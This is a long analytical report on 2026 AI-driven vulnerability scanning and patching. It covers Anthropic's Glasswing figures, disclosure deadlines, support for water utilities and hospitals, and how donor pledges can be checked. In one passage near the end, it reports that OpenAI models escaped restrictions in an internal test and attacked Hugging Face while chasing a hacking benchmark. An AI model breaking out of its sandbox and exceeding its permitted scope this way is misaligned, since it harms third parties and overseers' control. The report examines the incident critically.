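Confirmed findings also have to wait to be reported. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 reviewed findings. Some of the other 4,100 or so were probably duplicates or already fixed. However, Anthropic says it has many more confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity to report.

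The totals also understate how many reports maintainers received. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. The dashboard's figure for November is 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates, which maintainers still had to deal with. If all of the roughly 1,650 duplicates went out as reports, maintainers received about 31 reports a day rather than 21.

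In May, several had already told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

A growing backlog is less dangerous if maintainers fix the worst flaws first, and they seem to have done so. Anthropic estimated in May that 530 of its 1,596 reported findings were high or critical in severity. Maintainers had patched 14% of these (75) but only 2% of the other 1,066 (22). Better reports may explain part of this difference, because reviewers had checked about two-thirds of the serious findings and only about a tenth of the rest.

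### Missing patches and open deadlines

Besides the overload, Anthropic gave two reasons in May for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before the flaws would be made public, and Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice, and the company then has to find the change by scanning the code with Claude.

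The 90-day window was a good explanation in May but is a weaker one now. By November, the window had passed for all 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for these findings, about 970 findings, or three in five, would have had no known patch. The true number could be lower, because some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates and Anthropic may have missed patches for others.

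Newer reports lower the overall rate of 12.4%, since maintainers have had only weeks to act on some of them. The rate should rise over time, but it will never reach 100%, because some of the 3,225 unreviewed reports are false alarms and maintainers choose not to fix some real bugs.

The rate for OSS-Fuzz is much higher, with 77% of reports marked "Fixed". But those reports had built up over years, and each project had signed up for the service.

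Nobody knows how many patches Anthropic has missed. It may also have counted patches that have not reached users. Anthropic says on its main dashboard page that it counts fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but in its glossary it says only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that the maintainers have changed the code but not yet released a new version.

### 217 fixes or 629

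VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, in the ledger that Anthropic publishes with its dashboard. It calls the result "a staggering failure". The ledger lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with a status such as "disclosed" or "fixed". On the dashboard, Anthropic instead counts a finding as "patched upstream" if it knows that maintainers have fixed it since receiving the report. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed".

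The two numbers cover almost the same reports. According to Poireault, the ledger listed 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers and 217 as fixed. The total, 5,083, is four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087. So almost all of the other 412 patched findings must be ones the ledger still lists as reported but not fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI website, also treats the 217 as part of the 629.

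The wait before publication may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's policy in 2026 was to publish full technical details 45 days after a patch became available. If Anthropic changed the status to "fixed" only then, recent patches would be missing from VulnCheck's count. But at three patches a day, only about 150 would be that recent, well short of 412. VulnCheck also says Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in batches, so some entries may be out of date.

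The figure of 629 is therefore probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers have repaired. VulnCheck's other research also suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records for flaws it attributes to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes it counted. A CVE record does not prove that a patch exists, but projects often publish the two together.

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes it counted with all 37,966 candidates. This is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. But it is a reasonable way to judge the search as a whole, because an unreported candidate hasn't yet helped anyone. By the higher count of 629 fixes, maintainers had patched 1.7% of all candidates. So VulnCheck understates the number of fixes but is right that discovery is far ahead of them.

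As KIberblick points out, neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own software.

### When companies fix their own code

Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. That is about 100 a day, or 30 times the average patch rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure.

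The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many remained unpatched. But the explanation is convincing. A company can order its engineers to fix a flaw today and, if it runs the software itself, install the patch straight away.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports a much larger number for OpenAI's Codex Security, with over 500,000 findings "logged as fixed" across the 30,000 codebases it had scanned since a preview in March. That is an average of about 17 per codebase. A log entry is weaker evidence of a fix than a test showing that the flaw is gone.

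OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the "Defense Factory", in which AI agents continuously look for flaws in the company's own systems and prepare repairs. The Defense Factory grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people checked over 100 parts of the company's services.

The process starts with a list of all the company's systems and who is responsible for each. Agents search these systems for flaws, then try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system. If they succeed, they send the evidence and a tested patch to the responsible team. People review important changes and check that the patch works after installation.

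Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the list of systems was complete. Later, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and OpenAI stopped passing findings to teams until it got better at removing duplicates. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings on running systems. After this testing, the false positive rate was 0.81%. Some findings that agents could not reproduce may still have been real, because it was often difficult to set up a realistic copy of a system.

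Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the patches, and OpenAI had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and it sells the products the method uses. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* warns that even when a finding is marked as completed, the fix may not have been independently verified and installed. In follow-up checks, the company found that some patches in its code had not yet been installed on all its machines.

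OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other organisations to pause less important projects, make a named executive responsible and follow a six-week plan. It cites the financial technology company Ramp, where agents found and patched about 100 issues in six days while people reviewed the changes.

A volunteer project can't follow much of this advice. It can download the instructions that OpenAI gives its agents, but it has few people to reassign from other work and doesn't control its users' machines.

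### Help with checking and patching

Paid triage firms spare maintainers some work, mainly by correcting severity ratings, looking for existing fixes and writing clear reports. They reject only about 6% of findings, so filtering out false alarms helps less. Triage takes time, and Anthropic decided that some projects would be better off without the wait.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner therefore skips the review. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues that skipping it solves a problem for Anthropic but helps maintainers only if they have time to check the reports.

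Anthropic acknowledges on its *OSS Scanner* page that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity. Participation is voluntary, and Pogorelec notes that projects can pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline. These limits are sensible, but they mean the scanner does little for the projects with the longest queues.

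The curl project shows how much work a capable team has to do. The 45 OSS Scanner reports arrived in one bundle on 5 November, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg turned the 45 into separate public reports, partly by hand, and spread them over several days to spare the team. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

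By 18 November, the maintainers had assessed all 45 reports and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, but they had not yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs. That is just over two problems a day for 13 days, not far below the average of three patches a day that Anthropic recorded across all its projects. An active team can fix many minor bugs quickly, but Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

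curl has also found a way to share the work. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, according to KIberblick. Anyone can now help to assess them or write a patch. Attackers can read them too, but this is probably a reasonable risk for flaws that are unlikely to harm anyone.

KIberblick's publisher argues for more checking before anyone sends a report. It has reported 120 findings from its own AI search to 15 projects and says 80% are now fixed. It averaged eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the better result is not simply due to sending each project fewer reports. The publisher credits checking every finding and including proof. This is plausible, but the sample is small, the publisher supplied the figures itself, and it may have chosen projects whose maintainers respond quickly.

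Money can help if it pays for people's time. In May, Anthropic began working with Alpha-Omega, one of the initiatives behind the March cash grants, to help maintainers process reports. There is little evidence yet of how many extra patches such support produces. Anthropic's August fund consists of credits, which can't pay reviewers, but TNW (2026), a technology news site, sees it as an attempt to deal with the real bottleneck because some of its grants are for patching.

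OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays for people, and more than 30 projects had signed up soon after its launch. By November, Anthropic alone had reported findings to 680 projects.

### Shorter deadlines

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 or 45 days instead of 90, depending on how serious the flaw is. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write patches, and if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The PHP case supports the second reason, since Calif and Wiz found the same flaw separately.

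If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day deadline. Anthropic will agree on longer periods for some software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

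Anthropic did not always enforce the old deadline. It admits that some high-severity and critical flaws remain unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them. It is now giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and will then publish the reports.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a stricter policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team previously allowed up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch. Silvanovich argues that this extra time no longer makes sense because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

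Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for more serious flaws, which is reasonable because these could do the most harm. Project Zero uses the same deadline for all flaws, because a flaw's severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it.

Project Zero is shortening its deadline for fixing flaws in stages because software makers it consulted objected to an immediate change. They worried that it would give attackers details of flaws while the makers were still learning to fix them faster. They also said that strict deadlines could lead them to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws found elsewhere, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

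These objections are stronger for volunteers, because a shorter deadline doesn't free up more of their time for the work. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is within 30 days. But that average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then were still unpatched. If maintainers keep missing deadlines, Anthropic will have to publish many unpatched flaws or continue making exceptions.

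### Getting patches installed

Even a fast patch leaves what Silvanovich calls a "patch gap", the time between its release and its installation. Silvanovich wants software makers to deliver updates faster or protect users in other ways. For instance, they could switch off the part of a program that contains the flaw. This can be quicker than repairing it, but users lose that feature until the patch arrives.

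In May, Anthropic advised developers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with users who run software with known flaws. It also told organisations to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that do not depend on any single patch, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

According to Zorz, OpenAI is considering a more drastic solution, permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either warn the owners of vulnerable systems or patch the systems directly. It has also asked whether governments and operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to get into and patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could reach machines that nobody maintains any more. But a faulty patch could shut down a working system, and the people who depend on it might have no one on hand to restore it.

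## Help for utilities, hospitals and local governments

Water utilities, hospitals and town governments mostly run software and equipment from outside suppliers. When someone finds a flaw, these organisations have to wait for the supplier's patch, and they may be unable to install it without interrupting an essential service. Many also have few or no security staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun to offer them training and engineers as well as access to models, but neither company has published much about the results.

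### Operational technology in a water plant

A town's water tower is a simple example of operational technology. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a programmable logic controller, a small, sturdy computer that starts the well pump when the level drops and stops it when the tower is full. Staff can often change the controller's settings remotely, sometimes over the mobile phone network, without driving to the tower. Anyone else who can reach the controller and log in can change them too, without exploiting a software flaw. The US intelligence director's office has warned that far too many water utilities have outdated software, poor passwords and control systems exposed to the open internet, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*.

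In July 2026, hackers with suspected links to Iran attacked water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 US states. They locked many operators out of their own networks, and there were several temporary water shutoffs, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Two Minnesota towns coped well, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. In Braham, public works staff noticed a problem with the well that fills the water tower. Within an hour and a half, they had cut off the affected system, loaded a backup and got the plant running again. Residents never lost their water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. Plymouth found that hackers had got into controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage to higher ground. Officials disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran the equipment manually until they had dealt with the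 breach. These towns relied on a backup, manual controls and employees who knew the equipment, none of which usage credits can buy.

Control systems can stay in service for decades. Operators often cannot take them offline to patch them, so known flaws may go unpatched for years, as Constantin notes. Hospitals have a similar problem with equipment such as scanners and infusion pumps, which staff can't switch off while a patient needs them. Healthcare facilities and local water plants often lack the money and knowledge to install patches, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

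Most of these organisations are small. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 45,000 of the roughly 50,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that about 80% of systems lack even basic security precautions. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey on local government security in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A city or county office may have only one person for all its IT or security work.

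### What a model can do there

A model can do some of the desk work. An employee could give it the settings of the plant's firewall and ask which controllers someone could reach from the internet. It could read weeks of login records and pick out a login from an unfamiliar address. It could compare a list of the plant's equipment with public catalogues of known flaws and suggest which flaws to deal with first. For example, a modest flaw in an exposed controller might come before a severe one in a machine with no outside connection. This work depends on accurate records of equipment and settings, which a small utility may not have.

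After the July attacks, federal agencies advised water systems to disconnect operational technology from the internet where feasible and to use strong passwords. A model can identify an exposed controller, but an employee has to disconnect it, find another way to monitor the water tower and make sure the pump still works. If the controller is too old to secure, the utility has to buy a new one.

Models can save experts a lot of time, judging by a summer 2025 test described in Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted to speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders imitate a particular attack to find gaps in their protection. They built software that let Claude Sonnet 4 turn plain-language instructions into long chains of attack steps, and tried it on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.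 By their estimate, the model reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the researchers' tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, the model switched to another known method.

Defenders can rerun such an attack after changing their defences to see whether the changes worked. But the test used expert researchers and a simulated plant, which an ordinary utility does not have. A utility could not safely attack its own pumps while the town was using them. The experiment also relied on public facilities, because PNNL runs the simulation for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

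Models may be less useful for finding flaws in the control software itself. Dragos, a security firm specialising in operational technology, points out that most AI tools for finding flaws were built for and tested on ordinary IT systems. Dragos sells competing expertise, but it also uses Anthropic's models, so it has little reason to dismiss them. Even when a model finds a flaw in a controller, the utility usually depends on the manufacturer for a patch.

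### OpenAI's offers

After the July attacks, OpenAI offered water systems up to $1 million in free help. samsearch, a website for government contractors, cites a Detroit Free Press report that OpenAI offered Michigan $1 million in credits. This suggests that the limit applied to each state rather than the whole country. A state spokesperson confirmed only that Michigan had received the offer, though the website's headline says OpenAI "provides" the money. It is not publicly known whether Michigan accepted.

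OpenAI wrote in September that teams "were able to use" this support to review code and settings, check findings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. These are the right tasks, but the company did not name any utilities or say how many flaws they had fixed. No state or utility appears to have publicly refused the help. Some may well have refused privately, since Theori had trouble persuading operators of essential services to accept its system after the AI Cyber Challenge.

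OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which has thousands of public organisations as members, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. MS-ISAC shares information about threats and helps its members respond to attacks. OpenAI gives an initial group of members access to Daybreak, guided training and hands-on assistance. They use the models to find, check and rank weaknesses, and get help with coordinating repairs.

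The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, says participants will differ in size, region and experience with security. This range should show whether the approach works for both a town with one IT employee and a large state agency. The center also plans to publish guidance and lessons for others. The pilot is due to last six months, so if it began when OpenAI announced it on 3 September, it will end in early March 2027. Neither organisation appears to have published results by early December.

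Members that want to continue afterwards may have to pay. In September, OpenAI promised every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal ones, access to Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. It also dropped a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. Daybreak Red, for more advanced testing, stays at full price. The discount helps a state that already has a security budget, but a town without one may still be unable to afford access.

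OpenAI also holds meetings for utilities. It says participants in the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half of the US population. The group must therefore have included some very large utilities. It is unclear how many of the 45,000 smallest water systems OpenAI has reached.

Hospitals have received fewer specific promises. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI will also work with defenders in healthcare. Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center says subsidised access could help bring essential protection to the "last mile". There are no public figures for how many hospitals have taken part.

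### Anthropic's programmes

StateScoop reports that Anthropic's June programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments offers up to $15 million in credits, and that California and Texas have joined. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and SC Media reports that bodies overseeing power, water or transit may get more. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports a limit of 100 members. If all 100 received $100,000, $5 million would be left for larger awards. If the programme is separate from Project Glasswing, it raises the year's total for credits and subsidised access from $1.145 billion to $1.16 billion.

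A hundred members is a small number compared with the thousands of organisations in MS-ISAC, though a state that joins could use its credits to help its towns. According to Johnson, Anthropic has also offered large operators of critical infrastructure models and technical support for scanning and patching code, responding to incidents and simulating attacks. Anthropic has not published how many flaws these members or operators have fixed.

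Like OpenAI, Anthropic now gives governments a discount. In October it agreed to take 40% off several products for US public bodies at every level. It also said that about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude (Anthropic, *Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). That number covers all kinds of work, so it is a poor guide to how many use Claude for security.

In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that companies that supply operational technology and their industry groups were pressing for access to Mythos Preview. They argued that Glasswing had favoured big technology and finance firms and left out a part of critical infrastructure that hackers often target. Hitachi joined Glasswing in June, and Dragos has also joined.

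Both are also among the eleven founding partners of the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, in which Anthropic provides models and on-site engineers to help such firms repair their customers' systems. This suits operators without security staff, because they don't have to learn to use a model or pass Anthropic's vetting. It may also help with equipment that operators can't repair themselves. If Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, fixes a flaw in one of its products, it can offer the patch to every customer who uses that product.

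Sabin notes that it is unclear how the partners will test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. There is also no sign yet that the program will reach small utilities that cannot afford to hire firms like these partners. Anthropic says several partners are already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities but gives no figures. It is starting with a small group to learn which methods work.

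### The case for staff and public money

In August, the federal government launched Project Watershed 250, a pilot for water utilities in Texas. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, provide free services for six months (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky consider the pilot well intentioned but say that it does not address the underlying causes. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's six-month pilot, because a small utility still has its old equipment and no security staff when the free help ends.

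The critics also blame weak regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency has no clear power to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems. In 2023 it tried to strengthen security by reinterpreting existing rules, but backed down after industry opposition and legal challenges. A Senate bill would set tiered standards and spend $600 million a year on water cybersecurity. Spread evenly, that is about $12,000 a year for each water system, which would not pay for an employee but could replace some equipment or help pay for an expert shared by several towns. After the July attacks, AWWA (2026), which represents water utilities, asked Congress for support that it said utilities had "long needed".

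The federal government has cut back its own help. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost funding and staff and faced further cuts. In 2025, CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which had supported MS-ISAC, and switched to grants, free tools and direct assistance. A spokesperson for the center warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. OpenAI's pilot depends on an organisation that recently lost federal support. Six months of help from one company can't replace lasting public funding.

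An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. Those tools are of limited use to organisations that have no staff to run them.

Other donors have focused more on people and equipment. The Water Watch Center, run by the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers, pays security firms to advise rural utilities and monitor their networks. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that the center is helping utilities in 26 states. More than 100 water systems have contacted it since August, according to Teale (2026) in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*.

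In October, Accenture, Dragos and the training organisation SANS Institute launched a $10 million foundation for utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that up to 500 utilities will get hardware, software, training and installation help. The $10 million averages $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled. Dragos's tools also list the devices on a utility's network, and a model needs that list to rank risks.

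These programmes are better suited to a utility without security staff, but they are also small. A hundred water systems is about 0.2% of the US total, and expert help is hard to expand because the number of experts is limited. Models could let each specialist help many more utilities by cutting the time needed to prepare an exercise from several weeks to three hours.

The AI companies accept much of the criticism. OpenAI agrees that access only helps defenders who have the training and support to use it. Anthropic admits that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". It argues that models can still help repair weaknesses before attackers use them to cut off power or make water unsafe. That is a good reason to give credits to organisations such as MS-ISAC and Dragos, whose experts each serve many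 utilities. A town with one overworked IT employee probably needs help from one of these experts, and money for new controllers, more than its own account.

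## What the companies gain and how a pledge can be checked

A utility that uses a donated model may later become a paying customer. AI companies can also gain data on how their models perform, goodwill with governments and good publicity. A donation can still do a lot of good, but these benefits give the company a reason to present the results favourably, and outsiders have few ways to check its claims.

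### What the donors get back

Glasswing's members pay the list price once their credits run out. Anthropic reported that by June many of them were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before release. A company may search its old code only once or twice, but it keeps releasing new software, so these checks could bring Anthropic steady income. Anthropic also promoted Claude Security in its May and June announcements about Glasswing.

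Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, at about the time of its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that the timing was no coincidence, because the programme ties some of the world's largest companies to Anthropic and gives investors a reason to expect them to stay. Those ties may be looser than the article suggests, since Google and Microsoft have their own models and most of the outside launch partners also belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open-weight models. The filing also can't explain why Glasswing exists, because Anthropic launched it in April and said then that it should grow, but it may have affected when and how prominently Anthropic announced the expansion.

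Donors also learn from the recipients. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, a sales page, describes the preview as the company's way of learning how to release such a model responsibly. Partners helped write the code-scanning instructions that Anthropic now offers to other customers. The company also benefits from some of the patches because, as it said in May, the open-source projects it scans underpin "much of our own infrastructure".

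It is harder to tell whether the companies gain goodwill with governments. In its April announcement, Anthropic presented Glasswing partly as a matter of national security and offered to help local, state and federal officials. If it hoped for favourable treatment in return, it did not get it in June, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to its two newest models.

The publicity was certainly valuable. Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that many news outlets repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

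OpenAI made its largest pledge soon after its own models broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident the Open Secure AI Alliance uses to argue for open models. According to TechInformed, the models got around the restrictions in an internal test and attacked Hugging Face while looking for solutions to ExploitGym, an academic test of hacking ability. An independent assessment found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the open letter on cyber defence came out the next day, and OpenAI pledged the $1 billion a week later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) discusses the pledge alongside the breach and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

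The breach probably made a large gesture more attractive to OpenAI. But the company had been funding cyber defence since 2023, and the July attacks on water systems gave it another reason to do more.

A patch is just as useful when the donor has mixed motives. Google itself depends on open-source software, but the thousands of vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz helped to fix are fixed for everyone. Problems arise when the donor's interests differ from the public's. A company that wants customers may prefer recipients who can afford to pay later, and one that wants headlines may publish how many flaws its model found rather than how many were repaired. Looking at who received help and what came of it is a better way to tell whether this has happened than guessing at motives.

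### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Donated computing power is hard to audit because its use leaves no public trace. Only the company and the recipient know how many tokens a model processed for that recipient, and only the company knows the total for all recipients.

OpenAI has made a large computing pledge before. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.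 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of these people said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. That is far below 20% or even 5% a year, but it fits a plan to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. So even someone who knew the true share could not have proved in 2024 that OpenAI was behind schedule.

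After disbanding the team, OpenAI said it was still keeping the commitment. This could be true only if other safety work at the company counts towards the 20%, although OpenAI had made the commitment when it announced the team.

The pledges of 2026 are easier to check for two reasons. Companies state most of them in dollars, which appear on a bill, whereas an outsider could not calculate 20% of a total that OpenAI kept secret. The recipients are separate organisations that could contradict a false claim. But the shortfall in 2023 became public because employees talked to reporters, some of them at the risk of losing their shares. A utility or a volunteer project that depends on a donor for continued access may be reluctant to complain, and it knows only what it received itself.

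### What an outsider would need to know

To judge a gift, an outsider would need to know who received it, how much of it they have used, and what that use cost the company. The outsider would also need to know how many of the resulting patches users have installed, and how many of the patched flaws somebody would have fixed without the gift.

None of the 2026 programmes appears to publish the amount used, its real cost, the number of patches installed or an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. They differ in what they reveal about recipients and results. In the table, a dash means nothing is publicly known.

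| Programme | Recipients named | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | 11 outside launch partners, few of the rest | Total of verified flaws, examples of repairs |
| Anthropic, scans of open-source code | Projects, once the waiting period for a flaw is over | Flaws found, checked, reported and patched |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | First recipients promised | – |
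| Anthropic, state and local governments | California and Texas | – |
| Anthropic, Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 11 founding partners | – |
| OpenAI, $10 million in credits | Some of the first recipients | – |
| OpenAI, Patch the Planet | Nine initial projects | Reports on selected findings planned |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | MS-ISAC, but not the members taking part | – |
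| Google, Fairwind Program | – | – |

Anthropic's scans of open-source code are by far the best documented. Anthropic publishes a comparison of Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside security firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88% of them, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings (56%), so maintainers have good reason to treat that label with caution.

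Anthropic's scans are a small part of the total, but the other programmes publish much less. Three months after OpenAI announced its $1 billion pledge, outsiders have almost nothing to check it against.

Patch installation is often difficult to measure. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a patch it counts may not be widely installed. A software maker whose product updates itself often knows how many users have the new version, and researchers can sometimes read a server's version number over the internet. But usually only the operator of a pumping station knows whether a controller there has been patched.

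There is some evidence about what would have happened without the gifts. Besides the 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions one in OpenSSL that the company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. These are only the known cases. As more people search with similar models, the share of flaws that somebody else would have found should rise, so a donor that credits itself with every patch will increasingly overstate its contribution.

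### Anthropic's 90-day report

Anthropic published an "initial update" on Glasswing on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had given itself for a public report. VulnCheck had written in April that the full public account it expected in July would be "the real tell". No separate report seems to have appeared that month.

Anthropic kept the literal terms of its promise. The May update covered what the company had learned, gave the number of patches that resulted from its own scans, and described some repairs by partners, such as Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox. It also described how Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account.

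However, the update gave only a combined total for most partners' findings and omitted how many credits the partners had used. Anthropic promised "much more detail" once patches were widely installed. It could already have published the number of flaws each partner had fixed without describing the flaws themselves.

On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic said the count was probably too low because only some partners had supplied data in a survey, and it expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher".

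Five times 33,000 is 165,000, which is more than the 134,500 verified flaws of every severity. Anthropic must therefore believe that the total is also much too low, or that partners have yet to rate many of the flaws. Multiplying survey results is also risky, because partners who found many flaws may have been more willing to answer. And the 129,000 figure counts the flaws partners have verified, whether or not they have fixed them.

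### How the hashed ledger works

Attackers could use unpatched flaws if Anthropic described them, but if it kept quiet, readers would have to take its word that it had found any. It therefore publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the text.

Anthropic uses a standard formula called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a 512-bit string called a hash, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text, or to write a second text with the same hash.

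Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in an encryption library in April. It writes down the details and publishes only their hash. In August, after the maintainers have released a patch, it publishes the details. Anyone can then hash them and compare the result with the hash from April. If the two match, Anthropic had this exact text in April and can't have learned of the flaw from the patch.

Anthropic reveals each finding in the ledger in stages. At first, readers see only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, they also see its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the waiting period ends, they can see the project's name and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays in the list with a note, so the company can't remove its mistakes unnoticed. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

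The dates in the ledger do not by themselves prove when Anthropic calculated or published a hash. An earlier text about the ledger, copied in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*, promised that Anthropic would publish a hash "immediately" after an outside firm had confirmed a finding. But Garrity reports that the ledger was not updated from 22 May until about the beginning of September. Anthropic now says that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants proof needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time, which anyone can make.

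Anthropic also publishes a checksum, a hash of all the data behind each dated version of the page. Readers can use it to confirm that the figures match the company's underlying records and that nobody has altered their copy. It can't show whether those records are right. In September, Garrity found that one of Anthropic's lists contained 70 CVE records and another contained 82.

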